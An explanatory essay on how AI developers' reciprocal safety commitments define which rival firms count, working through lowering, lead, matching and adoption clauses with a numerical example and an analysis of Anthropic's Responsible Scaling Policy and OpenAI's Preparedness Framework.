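# Which rivals count in reciprocal AI safety commitments

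## What a reciprocal safety commitment is and how it names rivals

A reciprocal AI safety commitment is an AI developer's promise whose content or force depends on what other developers do. A company might promise to hold back a dangerous model as long as no other developer is close to building one, or to keep its safeguards at least as strong as its competitors'. It might also reserve the right to relax those safeguards if a competitor releases something dangerous without them. Each promise presupposes a set of rivals whose conduct the company will take into account, called the commitment's reference class. The commitments that Anthropic and OpenAI have published describe the reference class in only a phrase or two, and the wording of that phrase matters a great deal.

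### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards the company will require once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies that had done so by early 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

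OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the mechanism works. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to the public. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that point OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, and until it has worked out what adequate ones would be, it must halt further development. (These are the terms of April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

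So a framework, read literally, can require a company to stop. Stopping is expensive, and in a reciprocal commitment it can depend on what rivals do.

### Why firms make promises conditional

Suppose a company finds that its next model is dangerous and does not yet know how to make it safe. If it stops and its competitors carry on, they will build similar models anyway, and the public will face much the same danger. The careful company will have lost customers and money, and less careful companies will have taken the lead.

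Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic then rewrote it. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change by arguing that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. If one developer paused alone, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

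Such a situation is called a collective action problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes the definition from the philosopher Amanda Askell and colleagues: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that defecting is in its own interest. Felstead's example is the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. It is also possible that none of them wanted to pause, and the response to the letter doesn't show which explanation is right. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported a similar argument from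 OpenAI that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind, along with the company's statement that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

The argument has some force, but it assumes that rivals would carry on regardless of what the careful firm did. Anthropic's own chief executive gives reason to doubt this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If one firm's example can move others on small matters, a costly pause might move them on a large one. Williams and Freund argue roughly this when they say that a pause would have credibly signalled danger and could have spurred action on the collective problem.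 Amodei would presumably reply that a company influences the others most when it is in the lead, which is a reason to stay there.

Another problem is that every firm can make the same argument. Felstead notes that each firm may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so each concludes that it should keep going. The argument gives no way to tell which firm is right about being more careful.

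Still, Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, and they prefer an openly stated condition to an absolute promise that a company would break under pressure. A well-made condition can also target specific situations. A firm can stop without losing the lead if no rival is close. If every rival is already careful, it can match their precautions without falling behind. In those two cases, the firm has no excuse for not stopping, and it can promise to act without contradicting its own argument.

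### Four kinds of clause

Reciprocal commitments come in four kinds, which differ in what a rival has to do and what the firm must or may do in response.

A lowering clause lets a firm reduce its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. If a competitor releases a model that will explain to anyone how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the firm may loosen the filter that stops its own model from doing so. OpenAI's framework contains such a clause, with conditions.

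A lead clause obliges a firm to delay only while no rival is close behind. A company a year ahead of everyone else would have to hold its model back until it could show the model was safe, but could go ahead without showing this once a competitor got close.

A matching clause requires a firm to match its rivals' safeguards if those rivals are shown to be careful. For example, if every other company with a comparable model has secured it against theft by foreign intelligence services, the firm must secure its own model to the same standard before proceeding.

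An adoption clause obliges a firm to try to adopt a better safeguard once any one rival has it. For example, if one competitor finds a cheap and reliable way to catch users writing malware, the firm must make a serious effort to install something as good. Anthropic's current policy has a lead clause, a matching clause and an adoption clause.

Williams and Freund point out that these clauses start from different levels of safeguards. A firm with a lowering clause starts with demanding safeguards and may weaken them if its rivals are lax. A firm with lead and matching clauses starts with more modest safeguards and must strengthen them only if its rivals are careful or it is well ahead. The two firms could end up at the same level, but I don't expect them to, because the default level stays in place when the facts about rivals are unclear.

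### Marginal risk and open weights

When a firm compares itself with others, it considers marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. If a would-be attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a new model's marginal risk may be close to zero even when the overall risk is high. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews safeguards before a release, routinely considers which other companies' models have crossed the same thresholds and the public evidence about their protections.

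Marginal risk can be small for each firm while the total risk stays high. If several models offer the same dangerous help, withdrawing any one of them changes little, so each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds little risk. Williams and Freund warn that a company whose promise to pause includes an exit also has an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk is small when it is not.

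An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") the developer has published, so that anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, those powers pass to whoever downloads them. Mistral, a French developer, regards this as a strength. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argued that its customers can build in the controls their own setting requires, and that open models are a check on a handful of firms deciding what is safe for everyone.

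Open weights make rivals harder to compare. Some users will add safeguards and others will remove them, so an open-weight model has no single level of protection to compare with a competitor's. Publishing weights also permanently affects everyone else's marginal risk, because the developer can't repair a careless release afterward as it could if it sold the model as a service.

### Five choices that fix a reference class

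The most obvious choice is whether a firm counts developers everywhere or only those in its own country, whom the same legislature could bind. Neither OpenAI's lowering clause nor any of Anthropic's three clauses mentions a country. Leaving out foreign developers would be awkward for Anthropic, since Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A firm with that view is unlikely to delay because its American competitors are far behind if a Chinese one is close.

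A firm can also apply a capability filter, which counts only rivals whose models reach a stated level of ability. OpenAI counts systems at its own High or Critical levels. Anthropic, in its lead and matching clauses, counts developers that have or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. A demanding filter keeps a small, careless company from affecting anyone's obligations, but it also means the clause has no effect until a rival reaches the level.

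The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses do not specify whether a developer that publishes weights counts in the same way as one that sells a service, although OpenAI does treat a decision to publish the weights of one of its own models as a change that can call for a new assessment. A firm that considers only commercial competitors might overlook free models, but an assessment of marginal risk has to include them because attackers can use them too.

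The choice between one rival and all rivals is probably the most important one in drafting a commitment. Under a lowering clause, one careless rival is enough to permit weaker safeguards. Under a matching clause that requires all rivals to be careful, one careless rival cancels the duty, and under a lead clause one close competitor does the same. Only the adoption clause is triggered by a single careful rival, however many others are careless.

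Finally, a firm has to decide what evidence it requires about a rival. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic asks for "clear" or "strong" evidence, and concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. These high standards of proof have opposite effects. When the evidence is missing, a firm with a lowering clause has to keep its safeguards where they are, while a firm with a lead or matching clause has no duty to delay.

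Evidence is normally missing for some developers. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index, reported by Axios, covered nine companies. Its reviewers relied largely on public material and a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. A rival looking for "strong evidence" about those four would therefore have had less information, though their failure to answer doesn't prove they were careless.

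### The developers in December 2026

The leading American laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by Meta and xAI. The main Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind. Firms in more than one region publish their models' weights, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Europe's Mistral. Caution does not follow national borders either. The three companies with failing grades in the index that Axios described were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

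Any of these companies can be an outsider, meaning a developer that has not made the commitment in question, whether or not the reference class includes it. The floor of a commitment is the lowest level of safeguards it still requires of a firm. A firm that leaves an outsider out of its reference class keeps its floor steady but ignores a danger that may be real. If the firm counts the outsider, that company may change what the firm's commitment requires without having made the commitment itself. The question is then when an outsider sets the floor.

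## How the choice of rivals sets the floor: a worked example

Suppose five developers are each scored on their safeguards, from 0 (no safeguards) to 100 (the best anyone could build today). Firm A has signed a safety pledge and scores 80. Firm B is from the same country, has signed the same pledge and scores 70. Firm C is also from that country but has not signed, and scores 40. Firm D is foreign and scores 25. Firm E publishes the weights of less capable models and scores 5.

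A's pledge contains a lowering clause, which lets A reduce its safeguards to five points above the weakest rival it counts. The five points stand in for a promise to stay more protective than that rival, like the one OpenAI makes. A's floor is therefore the lowest score in its reference class plus five. (If that came to more than 80, A would have no permission to lower anything.)

| Rivals A counts | Weakest score among them | A's floor |
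|---|---|---|
| Signatories only (B) | 70 | 75 |
| All domestic firms (B, C) | 40 | 45 |
| Domestic firms and D | 25 | 30 |
| Everyone, including E | 5 | 10 |

A's floor drops by 65 points from the top of the table to the bottom, although no developer has changed its behaviour. The biggest single drop comes from adding C, before any foreign developer enters the class, but that depends on the invented scores. Whatever the scores, adding a rival can only lower the floor or leave it unchanged. Once A counts D, better conduct by B or C can't raise A's floor. If C doubled its score to 80, the floor would still be 30.

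### Any rival or all rivals

Any one weak rival triggers the clause in the example. Suppose A could instead go only as low as five points above all the rivals it counts. A's floor would then be 75 in every row of the table, five points above B's score of 70. Adding a careless developer to the class would change nothing, and adding one more careful than B would raise the floor. A wide class is therefore dangerous under an "any" clause but not under an "all" clause.

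A firm would probably object that the "all" version misses the point of a lowering clause. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it, so B's caution won't stop them if E's model will help. The objection is fair for deliberate misuse but much weaker for other harms, such as bad medical advice, where the number of people using each model matters.

### The indirect route

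Now suppose A counts only B and C, which gives it a floor of 45. C never signed A's pledge, but its own policy has the same lowering clause, and C counts D. C may therefore fall from 40 to 30. If it does, A's floor drops from 45 to 35 because of D, even though D is not in A's reference class.

The chain can be longer. If D had the same clause and counted E, D could fall to 10, then C to 15 and A to 20. Each extra firm in the chain raises A's floor by only five points, so A's floor of 20 is little better than the 10 it would have had by counting E directly.

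Even with the narrowest class in the table, a firm that A doesn't count can lower A's floor through one that it does. If A counts only B, but B counts C, then B may fall to 45 and A to 50. A's floor of 75 depended on B having a narrow class too. To work out its own floor, A has to read the policies of the firms it counts and of the firms those firms count.

The weakest developer in a chain can't use the clause, because five points above its weakest rival is already higher than its own score. Clauses of this kind therefore let all the other developers lower their scores almost to the weakest developer's, but never below it.

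Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger in real safety frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They argue that comparing risk with competitors' models allows "the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline", and that one defector could set off a rapid series of reductions. In October 2025 they found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. Some of those references are vague, and it isn't clear that all six firms would treat them as permission to lower their safeguards, but a chain of reductions needs only two firms with such a clause.

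This problem would not appear in a model with two players, because each player's only rival is the other party to the agreement and nobody has to choose a reference class. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), simulated developers could make safety agreements in pairs before they raced each other, and the agreements were highly effective at producing safe behaviour. The paper leaves commitments among many players to future work.

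### Lead, matching and adoption clauses

Suppose A is a year ahead of B and C but only three months ahead of D, and its lead clause requires it to delay a dangerous model as long as no counted rival is within six months. A must delay if it counts only domestic firms, but it may go ahead if it also counts D. E is too far behind to affect the result.

D would cancel A's duty to delay whether its safeguards scored 95 or 25. Two careful firms that are nearly level could therefore each be free to proceed because of the other, which is one reason to have a matching clause as well.

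Suppose A has a matching clause instead of its lowering clause. A promises to keep its score at 60 or above whatever happens, and to match its rivals if all of them can show a score of at least 65. If A counts only B, it must stay at 70 or above, but if it also counts C, the duty to match lapses and A's floor is 60. This would be true even if C raised its score to 85 but published nothing about how, because A would still lack the evidence that its duty requires.

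A strong rival can raise A's requirement instead. If B improves to 90 and is the only rival A counts, A has to raise its score by another ten points or delay. A sixth developer with a score of 95 might raise the requirement again, depending on whether the clause requires A to match its best rival or something like the average of its rivals. But one opaque or careless firm in the class cancels these increases. If A has no reliable information about anyone, the matching clause holds it only to 60, whereas the lowering clause would have kept it at 80.

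Only the adoption clause works better as the class of rivals grows, because each additional rival is another possible source of ideas and a careless one can't cancel the duty. Even E, with very poor safeguards overall, could invent an inexpensive way to detect tampered training data. Amodei similarly argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once a developer has published them.

This kind of imitation can be slow, though. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. An adoption clause might speed it up, but the clause requires only an effort, so it has little effect on A's floor.

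A firm doesn't have to use the same reference class for every clause. A could look for better safeguards at every firm, including E, and still count only B when deciding whether to lower its own.

### Keeping an outsider from lowering the floor

The simplest protection is for A to leave E, the outsider, out of the rivals it counts. The objection is that E's weights are online whether or not A counts E. A would keep refusing questions that E's model answers freely, which would annoy honest researchers and hardly slow down an attacker. The objection is right where E's model really does offer the same help, and a firm that ignored it would misjudge the danger. But A can study E's model, warn governments about it and help build defences without treating E's score as permission to reduce its own.

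Counting only a narrow class of rivals has a more serious drawback when the commitment includes a lead clause. If A counts only B and C, it may stop advancing while D overtakes it with much weaker safeguards. Anyone who thinks it matters which country reaches advanced AI first will find this hard to accept.

A capability filter is less drastic. It would exclude E but include everyone else, so A's floor would be 30 instead of 10. This makes sense as long as E's models are too weak to do serious harm. But once E's new model reaches the filter's threshold, A's floor falls back to 10, even though E is no more careless than before. Some real developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so a filter may not exclude them for long.

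Someone also has to decide when E has reached the level. Williams and colleagues warn that a firm may overestimate a rival's model, particularly if it relies on the rival's own announcements, and then use the mistake to justify weaker safeguards. Judging even one's own model is hard; Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A filter in A's policy also doesn't change C's policy. If C counts E without a filter, C may fall to 10 and A to 15.

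An absolute minimum deals with the indirect route more reliably. If A promises never to go below 60, its floors in the four rows of the table become 75, 60, 60 and 60, whatever clauses C and D have. One firm's minimum can also limit how far another falls. If B makes the same promise and A counts only B, A can never fall below 65. Anthropic has this kind of minimum for chemical and biological weapons, where it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what its competitors do.

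A has to meet its minimum even if no rival matches it. If meeting a minimum of 60 takes a lot of resources and D stays at 25, D may pull ahead, which conditional promises are supposed to avoid. The level is also hard to choose. A minimum of 30 would matter only if A counted E. A minimum of 80 would cancel the lowering clause and leave A with the kind of absolute promise that Williams and Freund think a company might not keep under pressure.

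A's minimum also does nothing to make C, D or E more careful. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that a race to the top needs to be paired with "lifting up the floor" through regulation. If the law required every domestic firm to score at least 60, C would have to improve, and A's floor with all domestic firms counted would rise from 45 to 65. If A also counted D, however, its floor would still be 30. A national law stops only the firms it covers from lowering A's floor, so A would still need to set its own minimum or count only domestic rivals. The shared standards that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes would have the same gap if foreign developers stayed outside them.

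A firm can also promise not to lower its safeguards if doing so would raise the total risk to the world. In the example, this would rule out much of the lowering, because A's models are more capable than E's. If A lowered its safeguards to 10, it would give attackers better help than they could get from E.

Even with equally capable models, the total would stay the same only under certain conditions, some of which Williams and colleagues list for misuse. Attackers would have to know that the careless rival's model existed and could help them. They would also have to be able to switch to it easily, which may not be true of an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. And two poorly protected models used together would have to be no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths.

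Pointing to a rival is an even weaker excuse for harm that nobody intends. If A has a hundred million users and E has fifty thousand, A would expose far more people than E could by weakening the protections that keep its model from encouraging suicide. A second poorly protected model also adds to the risk of losing control of a model. If each has a 1% chance of causing such an event, having two roughly doubles the chance.

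So a strict test of total risk would rule out many reductions. But A does the judging, and "no meaningful increase" allows a small one. *Marginal risk is BS* objects that a firm can pass such a test by moving in small steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, total risk rises by 10%.

A commenter on that post gave a different example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is about 89%. With only two developers it is about 86%, so the third can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk. The example shows that the test is weakest when the danger is greatest, though the commenter's aim was to correct the post's arithmetic.

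Holding the point of comparison constant may be part of the solution. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Every careless release makes the next one look more acceptable under the second baseline, but E's releases don't affect the first. However, a firm that uses a fixed baseline has largely given up the right to justify its releases by citing its rivals', so it faces much the same disadvantage as a firm with an absolute minimum.

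### What the example leaves out

A might never drop to its floor. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says only that the company "may adjust" its requirements, and a firm has commercial reasons not to use such a permission. Williams and colleagues mention customer trust and the reputational damage that would follow an accident. They also point to legal liability, since a company that removed a safeguard it had installed would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

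Their analogy is a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

How tempted a firm is to use the permission probably depends on whether it is winning. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding. In each round of its game, a player earned more by choosing the unsafe option, whatever the other player did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. But unsafe choices also built up a risk of losing everything.

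Over the whole game, two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 68 each if there were no such risk, and less as the risk grew. By these figures, both would have done better by always playing safe once the risk passed about 13%. The players who fell behind were still drawn towards the unsafe option. A company's board is not a player in a game, but A would probably leave its lowering clause alone while it was comfortably ahead and start considering whether to use it once D had overtaken it.

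The example also assumes that A knows everyone's score. In practice, A would have to estimate the scores, and firms keep some of their safeguards secret. A floor based on the weakest rival's score then tends to reflect A's largest underestimate. Suppose B and C both deserve a 60, but A estimates 45 for one and 75 for the other. The errors cancel out on average, but A concludes that its floor is 50 when it should be 65. Counting more rivals gives A more chances to underestimate one.

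The single score is the least realistic part of the example. The race model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses one, giving each firm a level of safety between 0 and 1. Firms that cut theirs to go faster encourage the others to do the same. But real safeguards are much harder to rank. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to grade twelve companies' frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and what developers commit to doing about a dangerous model. Some developers commit to deleting the model's weights, and others only to pausing development.

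A firm may be strong in one area and weak in another, which affects the floor. Suppose B scores 80 for its safeguards against biological misuse and 30 for its safeguards against hacking, while C scores 30 and 80. If A applies its lowering clause to each area separately, it may fall to 35 in both. A would then be keeping its promise to stay five points above the weakest rival in each area, but its safeguards would be worse overall than either rival's.

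## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its commitments related to competitors

Every major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has made some allowance for other developers' conduct. From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic could justify weakening its safeguards if a rival was reckless. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, drops that clause and instead describes three situations in which Anthropic must do more because of its rivals. It also contains a procedure for going ahead with a dangerous model because other developers' models are dangerous too.

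### The lowering clause in versions 1 and 2

The exception in the 2023 version was very narrow and would not have covered a rival that was merely careless. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it.

Version 2 (October 2024) extended the clause to many more rivals. In version 2.1 (March 2025), the clause is a footnote to the paragraph on how Anthropic can amend the policy. Anthropic wrote there that if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the danger would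 be small.

A capability threshold was a level of ability at which Anthropic required stronger safeguards. One such threshold was the ability to give significant help to someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree who wanted to build and use a biological or nuclear weapon. A model at that level needed the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include defences against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals. If another developer had been about to release such a model without comparable defences, Anthropic could have decided that its own model didn't need ASL-3 protections either.

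The footnote required only one such actor, which could be in any country and didn't have to be a company. Anthropic set no standard of evidence, and a forecast that someone would soon pass the threshold was enough. It also didn't promise to stay safer than the rival or to keep to any minimum standard.

If Anthropic lowered a safeguard under the footnote, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government. Since the footnote belonged to the paragraph on amendments, lowering a safeguard would presumably also have meant amending the policy. The Board would then have had to approve the change, and Anthropic would have had to publish it before it took effect.

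An open-weight developer could have triggered this clause without being careless in any other way. To meet the ASL-3 standard, a developer had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. In another footnote, Anthropic conceded that this may be "difficult or impossible" once the weights are public, because users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A developer that published the weights of a model above the weapons threshold would therefore probably have lacked equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to judge only whether the danger to the world was serious.

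The clause also undercut Anthropic's way of measuring danger. Anthropic tested a model against the weapons threshold by comparing the model's help with a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, but the footnote let Anthropic set the result aside because of what other developers had built since.

### The dispute over the earlier promise

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy without invoking the footnote, and an argument began about what it had originally promised. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Under its rules, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the training until it had that security. In the worst case it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights.

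Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks people read too much into this. He points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Williams and Freund agree that the footnote made every commitment conditional in principle, but say Anthropic gave the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause and failed to correct that impression.

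Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old clause read like an emergency exception and did not tell readers that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone relevant did the same. As evidence, Mowshowitz cites how Anthropic's staff talked about the policy. When a critic complained that it didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and appeared in bold on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast.

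Hubinger has since said that the reply described where the lines were, without claiming that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks that Anthropic and many of its staff, including Thomas, deserve criticism for presenting the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they were.

Karnofsky is right that the text allowed an exception, but it was narrower than the change Anthropic made. The footnote applied only once another developer had passed a threshold without safeguards or was about to. In the new version, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Someone who read version 2.1 and its footnotes carefully could have expected Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a particular dangerous rival, but would have had much less reason to expect it to give up the promise before one appeared.

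### Why version 3.0 has two lists

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of the collective action problem. To address it, the new version has two lists for each dangerous ability. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic promises to argue for the second list but does not promise to follow it alone.

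The lists differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a group backed by a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could take all of them and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

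Williams and Freund report another reason, which has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can call a risk high without obliging itself to stop.

The old policy was also hard to carry out. For the most capable models, it required roughly level 4 on the scale that RAND, an American research organisation, uses to grade the security of model weights. Level 4 would protect the weights from theft by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

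Mowshowitz accepts that admitting all this was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but objects to how far the change went. Under the old footnote, a reckless rival had to reach the dangerous thresholds first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have added more to its own list of commitments without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a requirement that the Board sign off on models above a certain level. They add that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

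### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic put its promises about rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In version 3.4 they are as follows.

| Scenario | Rivals that matter | Test | Evidence | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Any that will soon have a highly capable model | There are none | Clear | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
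| Competitors have strong safety measures | Those that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model | All can make such an argument | Strong | Equal or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Any competitor | One has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Strong | Make a significant effort to equal it, without necessarily delaying |

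The lead clause is the closest the current policy comes to the old promise to pause, but the duty is easier to end than to begin. It begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence about every competitor, and it ends when Anthropic stops believing that it has "a significant lead". Credible rumours about a rival's training run might be enough to end it. Anthropic doesn't say how many months "soon" means or how large a significant lead is.

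The matching clause covers every competitor that passes the capability filter. If Google DeepMind were the only other developer with a highly capable model, whether Anthropic had a duty would depend only on Google DeepMind's conduct. When the duty applies, Anthropic has to match its rivals' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell. The word "overall" seems to let Anthropic make up for weaker safeguards in one area with stronger ones in another, which leaves it to decide how much weight to give each area.

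Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained this clause by saying that if all competitors are "transparently doing the right thing", Anthropic will do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort. That isn't quite how the clause works, because a careless rival releases Anthropic from the duty without determining how low its safeguards can go. Anthropic then falls back on its own list of plans. How reassuring that is depends on the list, which is firm on biological and chemical weapons and much weaker on theft by states.

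The upleveling clause is the adoption clause discussed in earlier sections. It has no capability filter, so a small laboratory with a clever way of catching employees who copy weights would count. The cost test could exclude some good ideas. For example, if Google could run a safeguard cheaply only because it already owned the hardware, Anthropic might face a much higher cost and so have no duty to copy it. Williams and Freund single out this clause for praise and encourage other companies to adopt something similar.

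Mowshowitz and Habryka object to calling any of these promises commitments. They argue that after February, Anthropic can always reply that it never meant the word so strictly, and that "intending" would be more accurate. They have a point, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can propose a change, and the Board can approve it after consulting an outside trust. Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It amended the policy four times between February and July 2026. It may well amend it again, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a new framework on how fast AI development should go.

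Karnofsky doesn't claim much for the appendix either. He says it is meant to signal intentions, and that solving the coordination problem would take some other mechanism. He says it is loose because Anthropic can't easily find out how well protected its competitors' models are, or even how capable they are. A stricter promise might therefore commit Anthropic to an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

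### What "highly capable" means

The lead and matching clauses both depend on the term "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or just doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's online update log in April that it meant the rate of progress.

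Anthropic revised the definition again in July. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also qualifies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate of improvement in AI capabilities, provided that automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend would likely lead to still faster progress. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

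Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor, because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power to train models, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the rate, two such years of progress happen in one, so the factor is 9 × 9 = 81, whereas doubling the growth factor would give only 18. In version 2.1 Anthropic had put the normal factor at about 35 a year, which made the threshold 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

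Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if the overall rate of progress stayed the same, even if AI were responsible for that progress, as it would be if AI tools made up for other sources of improvement that had run out.

Anthropic designed this test for its own models. It uses the term to decide when one of its risk reports needs an outside review, and the appendix borrows the definition. The test is awkward to apply to a rival. For the first criterion, Anthropic would have to know whether a competitor's model, perhaps an unreleased one, could do the work of Anthropic's staff. The second depends on the pace of progress and its causes, and the best evidence about those is in the competitor's private records. Anthropic has such records for itself, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models. For any other company,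 it would have to rely on public results, hiring patterns and rumour.

The filter is also very selective. A rival with a poorly protected model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might have affected Anthropic's safeguards under the old footnote. That rival doesn't count under the new lead and matching clauses until it has, or will soon have, a model that can transform research.

### When no scenario applies

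Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model in January and clear evidence that nobody else is close. It has to delay until it can argue that the risk is contained. In April a careful rival catches up, so the lead clause lapses. If Anthropic has strong evidence of the rival's precautions, it now has to match them. In June a third company announces a comparable model with poor safeguards. The matching clause lapses too, although Anthropic's model is no safer than it was in January and the careful rival has changed nothing.

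From June onwards, Anthropic has only its own plans and the duty to look for better safeguards elsewhere. This gap is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone would be harmful if a close rival were careless.

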